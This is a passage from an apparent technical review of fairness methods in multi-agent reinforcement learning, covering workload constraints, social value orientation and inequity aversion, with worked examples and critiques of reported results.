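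The proof holds only if each agent receives the positions from its own point of view, a condition it does not state. If all agents receive the same list in the same order, identical networks will give them all the same heading, and swapping two entries may change that heading. The guarantee also covers only averages, so a single episode can still have one capturer and two helpers.

Grupen and colleagues measured unfairness as the gap between the observed distribution of captures and a perfectly even one. The symmetric pursuers were much fairer than ordinary ones by this measure. Grupen and colleagues acknowledge that the measure also rates slow pursuers that catch nothing as fair, because they all have zero captures.

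Imposing symmetry also caused captures to fall steeply once the pursuers' speed dropped below 0.9, which the paper attributes to the loss of roles. Symmetry still allows roles that depend on an agent's position rather than its identity. For example, "the nearest pursuer captures and the others herd" is a symmetric rule, though training evidently did not find one that worked as well as identity-based roles.

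A softer version lets each pursuer keep its own network but adds a penalty that grows with the angle between its heading and its teammates'. With penalty weights between 0.1 and 0.5, the team was slightly less fair but kept catching the evader at pursuer speeds down to about 0.7. A weight of 1 did worse than the strict version. At pursuer speeds above 0.8, fairness barely reduced the team's performance.

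Grupen and colleagues conclude that fairness reduces team performance only slightly when agents are skilled, but much more when they are unskilled. Their experiments changed the speed of the whole team together, so they did not test teammates who differ in skill. The proof does not cover that case either, because swapping a fast pursuer with a slow one changes how the game continues. If both followed the same rule, the fast one would probably make more captures.

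### Matching work to skill

If skills differ, an equal workload may be a poor aim. Ekpo and colleagues trained their hospital agents with a penalty that combines two terms:

penalty = a · (Gini coefficient of the workloads) + (1 − a) · (skill mismatch)

The weight a appears as α in the paper, but it is unrelated to the fairness exponent. The skill mismatch is 0 when the most skilled agent does each task, and rises as less skilled agents take over. Suppose there are two tasks and two agents, one with skill 1 at both tasks and the other with skill 0.5. If the more skilled agent does both tasks, the mismatch is 0 and the Gini coefficient is 0.5. If each agent does one task, the mismatch is 0.25 and the Gini coefficient is 0. Splitting the work is therefore better when a exceeds one third.

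The results are too noisy to show which aim is better. Most success rates in these tests were between 5% and 25%, over four runs each. The paper reports that a = 0.7 beat a workload-only penalty, with 13% success against 6%. However, the 6% result used a = 0, which under the paper's own formula penalises only skill mismatch. The setting that penalised workload alone, a = 1, succeeded in 5% of episodes and still left one agent with 47% of the work and another with 14%.

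### Workload as a constraint

*AdaFair-MARL* (Ekpo, Liur and colleagues, 2025) lets the designer set a minimum level of fairness. A fixed penalty does not guarantee any particular level, and someone has to guess its weight. An agent's workload is the number of task steps it completes, excluding moving and idling. The designer picks a minimum, τ, for Jain's index, which measures how equal the workloads are. With three agents, the index is 1 when they do equal work and 1/3 when one does everything. Training then searches for the highest team return among policies that meet this minimum on average over time.

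The algorithm does this by adjusting the weight of a penalty, called the multiplier. One update, with τ = 0.85 and a multiplier of 5, might go as follows:

1. The agents play, and complete 8, 2 and 2 steps. Jain's index is 0.67, which is 0.18 short of the threshold.
2. The algorithm subtracts 5 times the shortfall, about 0.9, from the team's reward for the episode, and improves the policies on the reduced reward.
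3. It runs the new policies and adds up the shortfall over every step. If that were still 0.18 at each of 50 steps, the total would be about 9 (ignoring discounting).
4. It adds 0.01 times this total to the multiplier, which rises to about 5.09.

If the team exceeds the threshold, the multiplier falls, though it always stays between 0 and 20. While the team is below the threshold, the penalty grows until it outweighs what the team gains from uneven work, or until the multiplier reaches its cap. The supporting theorem assumes that the return and the constraint are convex functions of the policy's parameters. The paper acknowledges that this assumption typically fails for neural networks, so the evidence for the method has to come from the experiments.

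Those experiments used the hospital simulator. Three agents with different skills had 50 steps to fetch a board, place it under the patient, perform chest compressions, fetch a mask and give rescue breaths. The team's reward was its progress through these tasks. The baselines used QMIX, a standard algorithm for training teams, with either no penalty or fixed penalties. The table gives averages over five runs.

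| Method | Success rate | Final multiplier or fixed weight | Jain's index | Episodes that met τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX, no penalty | 0.83 | 0 | 0.33 | not reported |
| QMIX, fixed penalty | 0.87 | 10 | 0.43 | not reported |
| QMIX, fixed penalty | 0.90 | 30 | 0.47 | not reported |
| Adaptive, τ = 0.55 | 0.93 | 3.6 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Adaptive, τ = 0.65 | 0.90 | 5.6 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Adaptive, τ = 0.75 | 0.90 | 7.4 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
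| Adaptive, τ = 0.85 | 0.86 | 20.0 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

At the strictest threshold, the agents shared the work far more evenly than under any fixed penalty, and succeeded almost as often. This result, the paper's best, suggests that the task does not need fixed roles.

The claim that the method reliably meets its threshold is harder to accept, because the columns are inconsistent. If 99% of episodes had an index of at least 0.75, the average could not be 0.67. The row for τ = 0.65 has the same problem. Plain QMIX has an average index of 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.10, which implies that some scores were below 1/3, but three agents cannot score that low once any of them has done any work. Perhaps episodes with no completed steps counted as zero, but the paper does not mention this.

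In the strictest setting, the multiplier also ended at its cap in every run, although it should have fallen once the agents met the threshold. This may be because the first completed step of any episode always gives an index of 1/3, and the algorithm counts these early shortfalls too. The penalty therefore in effect became fixed at a weight of 20. The fixed penalties in the baselines follow the earlier hospital study, which measured imbalance by the Gini coefficient, so the comparison may reflect the different formula as much as the adaptive weight. Running QMIX with a fixed weight of 20 on Jain's index would separate these two effects.

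### Treating groups of agents equally

Equal treatment of groups needs a different measure. *Using Protected Attributes to Consider Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adapts three definitions of fairness from research on biased classifiers. It starts from a protected attribute, which is one that should not disadvantage an agent, such as a car having a human driver on a road full of self-driving cars.

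- Demographic parity holds if agents with and without the attribute have the same expected reward, all else being equal.
- Conditional statistical parity requires this only among agents that share some legitimate factor, such as the car's top speed.
- Counterfactual fairness holds if an agent's expected reward would stay the same if only the attribute changed.

That paper contains no experiments, but *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the definitions in training. The game is partly competitive, because two groups of agents try to fill a field with berries of rival colours. Half the agents in each group can move only every second turn, and this slowness is the attribute. The training penalises gaps between slow and fast agents, both in the rewards they have already earned and in the rewards their networks predict.

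The penalty cut the demographic disparity by up to 50–60%. But under the fairest policy, the fast agents lost 56% of their reward and the slow agents lost 53%, so slow agents' reward relative to that of fast agents rose by only about 7%. Under another of the four fairest policies, both groups lost 47% and the ratio did not change. Most of the drop in disparity therefore seems to come from both groups earning less. For example, if fast agents earn 9 and slow agents earn 3, halving both rewards shrinks the gap from 6 to 3, but the fast agents still earn three times as much.

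The penalty was supposed to help the slow agents, but they ended up with half of what they had before. La Malfa and colleagues present the two groups' similar losses as a shared sacrifice, but any α-fair welfare function would rank this outcome below the original one.

### What the people served would say

None of these experiments measured whether people found the resulting division acceptable. The hospital agents represent nurses and doctors, and every completed step counts as one unit of work. A nurse might not agree that fetching a board is as much work as performing chest compressions. None of the studies compared agents' rewards with how much work they did either, so an agent that does twice the work for the same reward would count as fairly treated in one study and unfairly treated in another.

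## Experiments with agents given a social value orientation

A designer can also let each agent keep its own reward and add a concern for the rewards of others. Social value orientation (SVO) expresses the strength of that concern as an angle. Social psychologists developed SVO to describe how people divide money between themselves and a stranger, and researchers later built it into learning agents.

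### Measuring the angle in people

Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, measure the angle with six choices. Each choice offers a range of splits. In one of them, for example, a person can keep any amount from 50 to 100, and the stranger gets 150 minus that amount. The averages over the six choices give the angle:

angle = arctan((average given to the other − 50) / (average kept − 50))

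A person who always keeps as much as possible scores close to 0°. One who always gives the other person as much as possible scores 61°, and one who always maximises their lead over the other person scores −16°. Murphy and colleagues call people who score between about 22° and 57° prosocial. In a study at a European university, about 60% of participants were prosocial and most of the rest were individualistic. A few were competitive, and none scored high enough to count as altruists.

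The measure is fairly stable. When 46 people retook it a week later, 89% fell into the same category. It predicts behaviour less well. Among 100 other people, the correlation between the angle and cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma was 0.24, so the angle accounted for about 6% of the variation in their choices. *Wherefore art thou competitors?* (2024) reports only moderate agreement between this test and an older one in which people pick one of three fixed options.

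The angle also does not always distinguish between two kinds of prosocial person. Someone who always chooses the most equal split scores 37.5°, and someone who always chooses the largest total scores between 37.1° and 52.9°, so both could have the same angle. Yet if offered (5, 5) or (3, 9), the first would take (5, 5) and the second (3, 9). Murphy and colleagues therefore added nine choices to separate the two motives. Of 79 people who chose prosocially throughout, 54% were closer to wanting equality and 45% to wanting the largest total.

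### From splits of money to rewards in a game

In 2020, McKee and colleagues gave learning agents a social value orientation angle. They drew on interdependence theory from social psychology, in which people respond to how they value a game's payoffs, not simply to the payoffs in the rules, so a player who cares about the other player's payoff is in effect playing a different game.

Each agent has a target angle and compares it with the angle of the rewards that the group actually receives:

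reward angle = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

In the split (3, 9), the reward angle is 71.6° for the agent with 3 and 18.4° for the agent with 9. In (5, 5) it is 45° for both. The agent then learns from its own reward minus a penalty for missing the target:

utility = own reward − w · |target angle − reward angle|

With a target of 45°, both agents miss by 26.6° (0.46 radians) in (3, 9), and both meet the target in (5, 5). The agent that gets 3 prefers (5, 5) at any weight w, because it gains reward and avoids the penalty. The agent that gets 9 would lose 4 in reward, so it prefers (5, 5) only when 0.46 · w exceeds 4, or when w is above about 8.6.

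The penalty depends only on the ratio of the rewards, not on their size. At a weight of 20, when the rewards are (3, 9), the agent with 9 has a utility of about −0.3, so it would prefer that both agents got 1. A target of 90° has a similar side effect, because an agent can get closer to it by eating fewer apples, even if nobody else eats more.

### A second formula under the same name

Two years later, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, kept the angle but replaced the penalty with a projection:

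utility = own reward · cos(angle) + average reward of the others · sin(angle)

At 45°, this gives both agents a utility of 8.49 in (3, 9) and 7.07 in (5, 5). The two forms therefore rank the splits differently:

| Utility at 45° | (3, 9) | (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty form with w = 10, agent with the lower reward | −1.6 | 5 |
| Penalty form with w = 10, agent with the higher reward | 4.4 | 5 |
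| Projection form, either agent | 8.49 | 7.07 |

If we draw each split as an arrow, with one agent's reward along each axis, the projection equals the arrow's length times the cosine of the gap between its direction and the agent's angle. Among arrows of equal length, the one at the agent's angle has the largest projection. But (3, 9) has a larger projection than (5, 5) because its arrow is longer, and the extra length outweighs the 26.6° gap.

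McKee, Bai and Fiske present the projection as a new implementation of the same idea, but it gives the agent a different objective. At 45°, the penalty form with a large enough weight leads the agent to seek equal shares, while the projection form with two agents leads it to seek a large total. Murphy and colleagues had to separate these same two motives in prosocial people. A result obtained with one form therefore may not hold for the other.

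The projection is easier to interpret. Dividing it by cos(angle) gives the agent's own reward plus tan(angle) times the others' average reward, so tan(angle) is the agent's altruism level λ, applied here to rewards instead of logarithms. An angle of 0° gives λ = 0, 45° gives 1, and 75° gives 3.7. Between 26.6° and 63.4°, both agents prefer rewards of (3, 9) to (5, 5). Below that range, the agent with 3 is selfish enough to prefer (5, 5), and above it, the agent with 9 is altruistic enough to prefer (5, 5).

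The 2022 study trained agents at 0° and 45° in Coins before people played with them. Coins has the same rewards as Kim and Sycara's Unfair Coins, but both colours are equally common. At 45°, a coin of the agent's own colour is worth 0.71 to it, while a coin of the other player's colour is worth 0.71 − 2 · 0.71 = −0.71, because the other player loses 2 when the agent takes it. The 45° agents learned to leave the other player's coins alone, and the pair's total return rose. Agents at 0° took every coin they could, and their total return stayed near zero, as expected when half the coins add 1 to the total and half subtract 1.

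### Uniform and mixed populations

In their 2020 study, McKee and colleagues used the penalty form to test whether populations do better when their members have different angles. They trained populations of 30 agents in HarvestPatch and Clean Up. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps and included five agents from the population. For each game, they trained 80 mixed populations and 12 uniform ones, four each at 0°, 45° and 90°. The angles in a mixed population followed a normal distribution with a mean of 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° or 75° and a standard deviation between 5.6° and 11.3°.

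Interdependence theory gives a reason to expect mixing agents with different orientations to help. Two completely altruistic agents that must choose between payoffs of (3, 9) and (9, 3) disagree as much as two selfish ones do, because each wants the other to have the 9. If one of them is less altruistic, it can take the 9.

The table shows average total returns and equality scores, where 1 means equal rewards.

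| Population | Total, HarvestPatch | Equality, HarvestPatch | Total, Clean Up | Equality, Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The totals appear to cover all 30 agents, since that fits the median returns in the paper. If so, the best result in Clean Up is about 65 per agent. In that game, the mixed populations with a mean of 75° earned more than three times as much as the uniform altruists and shared it far more evenly. In HarvestPatch, the same mixed populations earned less than the uniform altruists but again shared it more evenly. The median return was higher in mixed populations than in uniform ones in both games, at 27.8 against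 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 against 4.2 in Clean Up.

These figures don't show that mixing caused the improvement. The comparison of medians is between pooled uniform populations at 0°, 45° and 90° and pooled mixed populations with means from 15° to 75°, so the two groups differ in their typical angle as well as in their diversity. The study had no uniform population at 75°. Perhaps 75° is a better target than 90°, because an agent at 90° misses its target whenever it eats.

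The mixed and uniform populations have only one mean angle in common, 45°. At that mean, the mixed populations earned 764 in HarvestPatch and the uniform ones 666, but the mixed totals had a standard deviation of 236. In Clean Up, both earned almost nothing. If diversity itself increased earnings, a wider spread of angles should also have helped. It helped slightly in HarvestPatch when the mean was high, but the corresponding effect in Clean Up was not statistically significant.

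The weight w complicates the comparison further. McKee and colleagues chose it by training populations of 20 altruists and keeping the value with the highest total, which was 0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Clean Up. They did not tune it for agents at 45°, so those agents' failure in Clean Up may reflect the weight as much as the angle. The penalty applies at every step, so it can become large even though these weights are far smaller than 8.6. With angles in radians and w = 0.2, a constant gap of 0.46 would subtract about 93 from an agent's reward over an episode, which is more than the average agent earned in any of the populations. The social term could therefore easily outweigh the reward from apples.

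The agents' behaviour gives better evidence that the angle works as intended. The researchers took one mixed population per game, with a mean angle of 75°, and recorded 100 episodes. In Clean Up, agents with higher angles cleared more waste and tended to leave for the river while apples were still in view. In HarvestPatch, they more often spared the last apple in a patch and kept further away from other agents, which prevented several agents from stripping the same patch. The agents were still somewhat more selfish than their targets implied. Both populations came from those that had performed well in training, so the pattern might not appear in populations that failed.

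### Testing the agents with strangers

Defenders of mixed populations argue that diversity produces more general policies, which work with many kinds of partner. The 2020 study inferred this generality from the median return among agents that had trained together, without testing them with unfamiliar partners. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gemp, Anthony and colleagues, 2022) repeats the claim about the 2020 results and suggests that evolution might favour diverse groups for the same reason.

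Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, ran such a test, using the projection form. In three of their games, two players walk around collecting green items, which stand for cooperation, and red items, which stand for defection. When they interact, the mix of items each has collected determines the payoffs. A player's own payoffs are:

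| | Stag Hunt | Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| It cooperates, the other defects | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| It defects, the other cooperates | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Both defect | 2 | 0 | 1 |

For each game, the researchers trained four agents with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, and repeated the training three times. They also trained four selfish agents for comparison. The selfish agents all collected similar mixes of items, while the share of green items among the SVO agents rose with the angle.

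Stag Hunt shows how the angle can have this effect. In this game, cooperating is the better choice only if the partner is likely enough to cooperate too. Given the payoffs, a selfish agent should cooperate when it puts that probability above 50%. Under the projection, the threshold is 11% for an agent at 75° and 68% for one at −15°. The altruistic agent takes the risk more readily because cooperating also benefits its partner.

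The fourth game, Externality Mushrooms, has five players, and its experiment added an agent at 90°. Agents with low angles mostly ate mushrooms that reward only the eater, and sometimes ate ones that reduce the eater's reward by 0.1 and can destroy other mushrooms. Agents with high angles ate more of the mushrooms that reward the other players.

To test generality, Madhushani and colleagues froze the SVO agents and trained a new, selfish agent to earn as much as possible with them. They then paired this agent with partners it had never met from the Melting Pot 2.0 test suite. In the two-player games, these included unconditional cooperators and defectors, players that copy their partner's last move, and players that stop cooperating for good after one defection. The scores below are averages over the test partners, scaled so that the best agent with each partner gets 1 and the worst gets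 0. Some agents also trained with earlier, less skilled versions of their partners.

| Training | Stag Hunt | Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma | Externality Mushrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against SVO agents | 0.876 | 0.696 | 0.738 | 0.619 |
| Against SVO agents and their earlier versions | 0.830 | 0.668 | 0.702 | 0.764 |
| Against selfish agents | 0.856 | 0.745 | 0.777 | 0.612 |
| Against selfish agents and their earlier versions | 0.847 | 0.723 | 0.783 | 0.846 |
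| Ordinary selfish agent | 0.850 | 0.723 | 0.754 | 0.660 |

Training against SVO agents gave the best result only in Stag Hunt. There it beat training against selfish agents by 0.02, based on three training runs, and the paper doesn't report how much the runs varied. In the other three games, the best agent in the table had trained against selfish agents. Madhushani and colleagues claim only that the diversity helps in some situations, and their evidence for this is mostly the small difference in Stag Hunt.

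The paper does offer a plausible explanation for the new agent's lead in Stag Hunt. The new agent had met both cooperators and defectors in training, and it learned to cooperate mainly with cooperators. Agents trained against selfish partners had met only defectors, so they always defected. The paper adds that an agent loses nothing by occasionally cooperating with a defector because both choices yield the same payoff, but in the paper's own payoffs, cooperating with a defector yields 0 and defecting yields 2.

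In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the new agent learned to defect against everyone, because the SVO agents either always cooperated or always defected. The payoffs make such rigid behaviour likely. Under the projection, an agent gains by cooperating with a cooperator if its angle is above 33.7°, and with a defector if its angle is above 14°. Agents at 60° and 75° therefore prefer to cooperate whatever the other agent does, and agents at −15° and 0° prefer to defect.

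Adding more angles would not have solved this, because in a single round of this game no angle makes an agent cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. That behaviour would teach a selfish partner to cooperate. An agent with an angle between 14° and 33.7° would do the opposite, cooperating with defectors and exploiting cooperators. Agents could still learn to reciprocate over repeated rounds.

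### Later versions of the angle

Other researchers have changed the formula or used the angle for a different purpose. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combine a concern for others with a preference for equality. For two agents, with s as the weight an agent puts on itself, the utility is

utility = (s · own return^ρ + (1 − s) · other's return^ρ)^(1/ρ)

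At ρ = 1, this is a plain weighted average. As ρ falls, the lower return counts for more. With equal weights, (3, 9) scores 6 and (5, 5) scores 5 at ρ = 1, but at ρ = −1 they score 4.5 and 5. The number ρ does the same job as 1 minus the fairness exponent, so the ranking flips at about −0.26. (The paper describes ρ = 0 as indifference to inequality, but at that value the formula is a geometric mean, which already favours even shares.)

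In this version, the designer chooses separately how much an agent cares about others and how much it cares about equality, which a single angle does not allow. It also compares returns instead of per-step rewards, because agents rarely eat apples at the same moment. Wei and colleagues report that their agents collected more reward in Clean Up and Harvest than self-interested or inequity-averse agents, and shared it more evenly.

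*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) uses the SVO angle to describe behaviour in encounters between pedestrians and vehicles. It calculates the angle at each moment from how efficiently the two have been moving and how their current speeds compare with the human average. A larger angle counts as more altruistic. This measures the angle without asking anyone to split money, but speed is an imperfect sign of motive, because a driver who slows down to read a street sign could look as considerate as one who is giving way.

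Raising the angle produced more cooperative behaviour under both formulas and in games as different as Clean Up, Coins and Stag Hunt. The evidence that mixing angles helps is weaker, because the 2020 study lacked the necessary comparison and the 2023 study found no clear advantage from mixing in any of its games.

### Choosing the angle

In the 2020, 2022 and 2023 studies, the experimenters set every agent's angle before training. In *Social Behavior as a Key to Learning-based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Dilemmas*, He, Duhan and colleagues (2024) object that fixed roles suit games with a stable division of labour but not robots in a corridor, where the situation determines which robot should give way. Their robots learn to choose their own angles as they go.

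A suitable angle also depends on the size of the group, because both formulas use the average reward of the others. Under the projection, an agent values every agent's reward equally when tan(angle) is one less than the number of agents, which gives 45° for two agents and 76° for five. Suppose an agent in a group of five can give up one apple to clean the river, which lets the other four eat three more apples in total. The others' average rises by only 0.75, so an agent at 45° would not clean, even though the group would gain a net two apples. An angle that makes agents serve the group in Coins may therefore leave them too selfish in Clean Up.

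The average also hides inequality among the others. If an agent has 6 while two others have 3 and 9, its reward angle is 45°, the same as if all three had 6. Even the penalty form, which at 45° rewards equality between an agent and the average, gives this agent no reason to help the one with 3. He et al. criticise the average for a related reason. It includes agents uninvolved in the conflict at hand, so each of their robots considers only the agent whose path is most likely to clash with its own.

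Both formulas also require each agent to receive the others' true rewards throughout training. This is easy in a simulation, where the program computes everyone's rewards anyway. It would be harder if the agents belonged to rival companies, each with a reason to misreport its agent's rewards. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) sets out to remove this requirement.

Research on SVO in people gives little guidance on which angle to choose for a learning agent. The two fields use different scales, since a perfect altruist scores 61° on the test by Murphy and colleagues but has an angle of 90° as a learning agent. More importantly, none of the participants in their main study counted as an altruist. The populations that earned the most in the 2020 experiments, with average angles of 75° and 90°, had a degree of altruism that the study did not find in people.

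## Experiments with agents that dislike inequality

At a target of 45°, the penalty form of social value orientation makes an agent seek equal rewards, but it treats earning less than others the same as earning more. Inequity aversion treats the two separately. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed it in 1999 to explain choices in laboratory games that pure self-interest does not predict, and Hughes and colleagues adapted it for learning agents nearly two decades later.

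### One weight for being behind, one for being ahead

For agent i in a group of N, with own reward r_i, the Fehr-Schmidt utility is

utility = r_i − a/(N − 1) · (sum of the others' leads over i) − b/(N − 1) · (sum of i's leads over the others)

In the split (3, 9), the agent with 3 has a utility of 3 − 6a and the agent with 9 has 9 − 6b. In (5, 5), the rewards are equal, so both agents have a utility of 5. The agent with 3 prefers (5, 5) at any weight, while the agent with 9 prefers it only if b exceeds 2/3. This threshold doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. It would be the same for (30, 90) and (50, 50), whereas the penalty form of SVO would need ten times the weight.

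The weight a can also make an agent want others to lose. Once a exceeds 1/2, the agent with 3 would rather have (0, 0) than (3, 9). If it can fine the other agent under the rules of Clean Up, the fine lowers its own reward by 1 and the other's by 50, which turns (3, 9) into (2, −41). With b = 0.05, the fine raises its utility when a exceeds 0.525, although it lowers the pair's total reward by 51.

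Fehr and Schmidt argued that most people mind being behind more than being ahead, meaning that a is larger than b. Hughes and colleagues call the evidence for this mixed.

### Comparing running rewards

Since agents eat their apples at different moments, Hughes and colleagues compare running rewards instead of the rewards at each step:

running reward now = k · (running reward one step ago) + reward at this step

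The number k is between 0 and 1, so old apples gradually stop counting. At every step, each agent receives its own reward minus the two penalties, calculated from the running rewards. (The printed formula has a slip in its last term, but the one-shot version shows what it should be.)

The penalties apply at every step, so even small weights can produce large total penalties. Suppose k is 0.95. Eating an apple then adds 1 to an agent's running reward at that step, 0.95 at the next, and so on, for a total of 20. If no other agent eats, a weight of b = 0.05 gives the agent a total penalty of about 1, which cancels the reward from the apple. The values that worked best in the 2018 experiments were b = 0.05 and a = 5. In a group of five with k = 0.95, a = 5 means that each apple one agent eats reduces the total reward of an agent that has not eaten by about 25. These weights are therefore not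 comparable with the one-shot threshold of 2/3.

### What the 2018 agents learned

In Clean Up, an agent that is averse to being ahead can reduce its penalty either by not eating apples or by cleaning the river so that apples grow for the others. Hughes and colleagues argue that it soon learns to clean through trial and error. In their experiments, groups of five such agents collected far more apples than selfish agents did. The agents did not share the work equally, and two of the five consistently cleaned large amounts of waste.

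Aversion to earning less than others did not help in Clean Up. It gives an agent a reason to fine those who eat, but a fine does not make cleaning more attractive to them.

The results were reversed in Harvest, where the chance that an apple regrows in an empty spot depends on how many apples are nearby: 5% per step with three or more, 0.5% with one and zero with none. Agents have to limit how much they eat, and a fine discourages overeating as it happens. One agent with a strong aversion to being behind was enough to keep a group of five from stripping the field. Aversion to being ahead brought only a small improvement, even when all five agents had it.

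Fining was a solution, but Hughes and colleagues describe the losses to fines as huge. They also built a small game in which one agent starts with half as many apples as the other and can press a button to destroy the other's remaining apples. The agent gains nothing by pressing it, but agents averse to being behind did so.

Aversion to being ahead has a different weakness because it works only if enough agents have it. If only a few did, selfish agents would exploit them. In a simplified model by Hughes and colleagues, a defector earns d in the short term and a cooperator earns a smaller amount, c. If a share p of the population cooperates, the penalty for being ahead reduces the defector's reward by b · p · (d − c), where b is the accumulated weight. Cooperating is then the better choice only when b · p exceeds 1.

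In a further experiment, Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, and the benefit disappeared. Selfish agents struggle partly because the damage from overeating or neglecting the river comes long after the act, and learning algorithms are bad at connecting the two. A penalty for inequality comes immediately, so it may help by giving an agent an early signal of its own future losses as well as by making it take others into account.

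### Combining altruism with a dislike of inequality

Wei and colleagues posted their study in July 2026, but the manuscript carries a 2022 conference line and its comparison methods date from that time. Their utility function replaces two separate penalties with a weight s on an agent's own return and a parameter ρ, where lower values of ρ favour equality more strongly. The function uses agents' future returns, so an agent that is cleaning gets credit for the apples it will eat later. With a running reward, that agent would appear to be falling behind.

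In Clean Up, Wei and colleagues used s = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, so each agent cares more about the other than about itself. At these values, the agent with 3 rates (3, 9) at 6.6 and prefers it to (5, 5), even though it is behind. The agent with 9 rates (3, 9) at 4.3 and prefers (5, 5). Under Fehr-Schmidt, by contrast, the agent that is behind always prefers (5, 5).

The formula can't handle negative returns directly, so it is applied to gains and losses separately, and the result for losses is subtracted. This reverses the preference for equality when both agents lose. With equal weights and ρ = −1, returns of (−3, −9) score −4.5 and (−6, −6) score −6, so the agents prefer the uneven loss. Returns were negative early in training, when agents still fined each other at random.

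The experiments used two agents. In Clean Up, the cleaning beam failed half the time, and each method had ten training runs. The table gives results per episode of 1,000 steps. Evenness is 1 when both agents do or receive the same amount and 0 when one agent accounts for all of it.

| Agents learn from | Total reward | Evenness of reward | Cleaning actions | Evenness of cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
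| Own reward | 120 | 0.34 | 180 | 0.00 |
| Average reward of the pair | 180 | 0.06 | 280 | 0.00 |
| Inequity aversion | 140 | 0.60 | 170 | 0.22 |
| Altruism and fairness combined | 310 | 0.77 | 300 | 0.74 |

Agents that learned from the average reward cleaned almost as much as those with the combined utility, but one agent did all the cleaning and the other ate nearly all the apples. With the combined utility, both agents cleaned regularly in nine of the ten runs. The number fell to six of ten when the beam always worked, perhaps because one agent could then come closer to doing enough cleaning alone.

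Wei and colleagues also varied the two parts of the utility separately in Clean Up. Lowering s, which makes agents more altruistic, increased the amount of cleaning, but at very low values of s both reward and work became very uneven. Lowering ρ, which makes agents more concerned with equality, left the amount of cleaning unchanged and spread both the work and the apples more evenly.

In Harvest, the combined utility produced a total of 720 per episode, compared with 490 for selfish agents and 430 for inequity-averse ones. Equality was high under every method, so the gain came almost entirely from altruism. These figures come from a single random seed. Wei and colleagues tuned s and ρ for their own agents but mention no similar search for a and b, so the inequity-averse agents may have done poorly for lack of tuning.

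### When agents cannot earn the same

All the agents in these experiments could earn the same rewards from the same actions. When that isn't so, a gap in rewards may say nothing about who is cooperating. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, illustrate the problem with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second prisoner has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. Payoffs are years in prison, counted as negative:

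| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| First defects | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

If both prisoners cooperate, the second is behind by 5 years. If the second defects instead, it serves one year less and is behind by only 2, because the first now serves longer. Defecting therefore raises its Fehr-Schmidt utility by 1 + 3a, compared with 1 for a selfish prisoner, so the gain grows with a, the prisoner's dislike of being behind.

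Aversion to being ahead doesn't help either, because the second prisoner is never ahead. Without the extra five years, defecting against a cooperator would put it ahead by 3, for a net gain of 1 − 3b, so a weight b above 1/3 would stop it from defecting.

Demir and colleagues make three corrections, which they apply to both inequity aversion and the penalty form of SVO:

- Each agent's running reward is rescaled so that the lowest value it has had in the episode becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Agents compare these rescaled values.
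- Agents whose actions affect the environment more get a larger weight on their social term. The designer sets these weights by hand.
- Agents tell those they can see how well they are doing and pass on the latest figures they have for agents out of view, so that no agent needs access to everyone's rewards.

In the prison example, rescaling puts both prisoners at 0.67 when they cooperate. A prisoner that defects against a cooperator moves to 1 and its victim to 0, so it now gains 1 − b by defecting. The penalty again discourages defection, but prevents it only if b exceeds 1.

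Rescaling also changes what counts as fair. Suppose two agents eat the same number of apples, but the second gets three times as much reward for each, so their rewards are (3, 9). After rescaling, this split counts as perfectly fair, and neither agent has a reason to move towards (5, 5). Demir and colleagues compare their approach to progressive taxation, but rescaling alone doesn't narrow the gap, and only the larger weights require more of the stronger agents.

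The method can also hide exploitation, because it rescales by what an agent has earned so far rather than by what it could earn. If one of two equally able agents keeps the other away from the apples, their running rewards might peak at 9 and 3. Rescaling turns both peaks into 1, so the exploited agent looks as well off as the one exploiting it.

The training experiments used Coins with two agents and Harvest with ten. In one version of each game, half the agents earned 0.5 per item and half earned 1.5. In Coins, ordinary inequity aversion produced some cooperation, but the agent with the higher rewards still took many of the other's coins. With the corrections, both agents collected only their own coins.

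In Harvest, ordinary inequity aversion penalised the low earners so heavily for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners took all the apples. Under the penalty form of SVO, low earners targeted the high earners with a beam that removes a player from the game for 25 steps, which narrows the gap in earnings. With the corrections, low earners no longer did this, and both types left more apples for later.

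Demir and colleagues also gave some agents more powerful actions instead of higher rewards. In Harvest, for example, five of the ten agents got a wider beam. Ordinary inequity aversion raised returns there but widened the gap between the two types of agent, while the corrected version closed it.

These results appear as learning curves without final numbers. The main comparisons apply all three corrections at once, so the results show that the combination works in these games but not how much each correction contributes.

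### Judging others by one's own rewards

Demir and colleagues' agents still have to report honestly how well they are doing. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (October 2026), Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose withhold this information as well. During training, each agent receives what the others observe and do, but only its own rewards. It then estimates how the others are faring:

1. It learns a model that predicts its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next.
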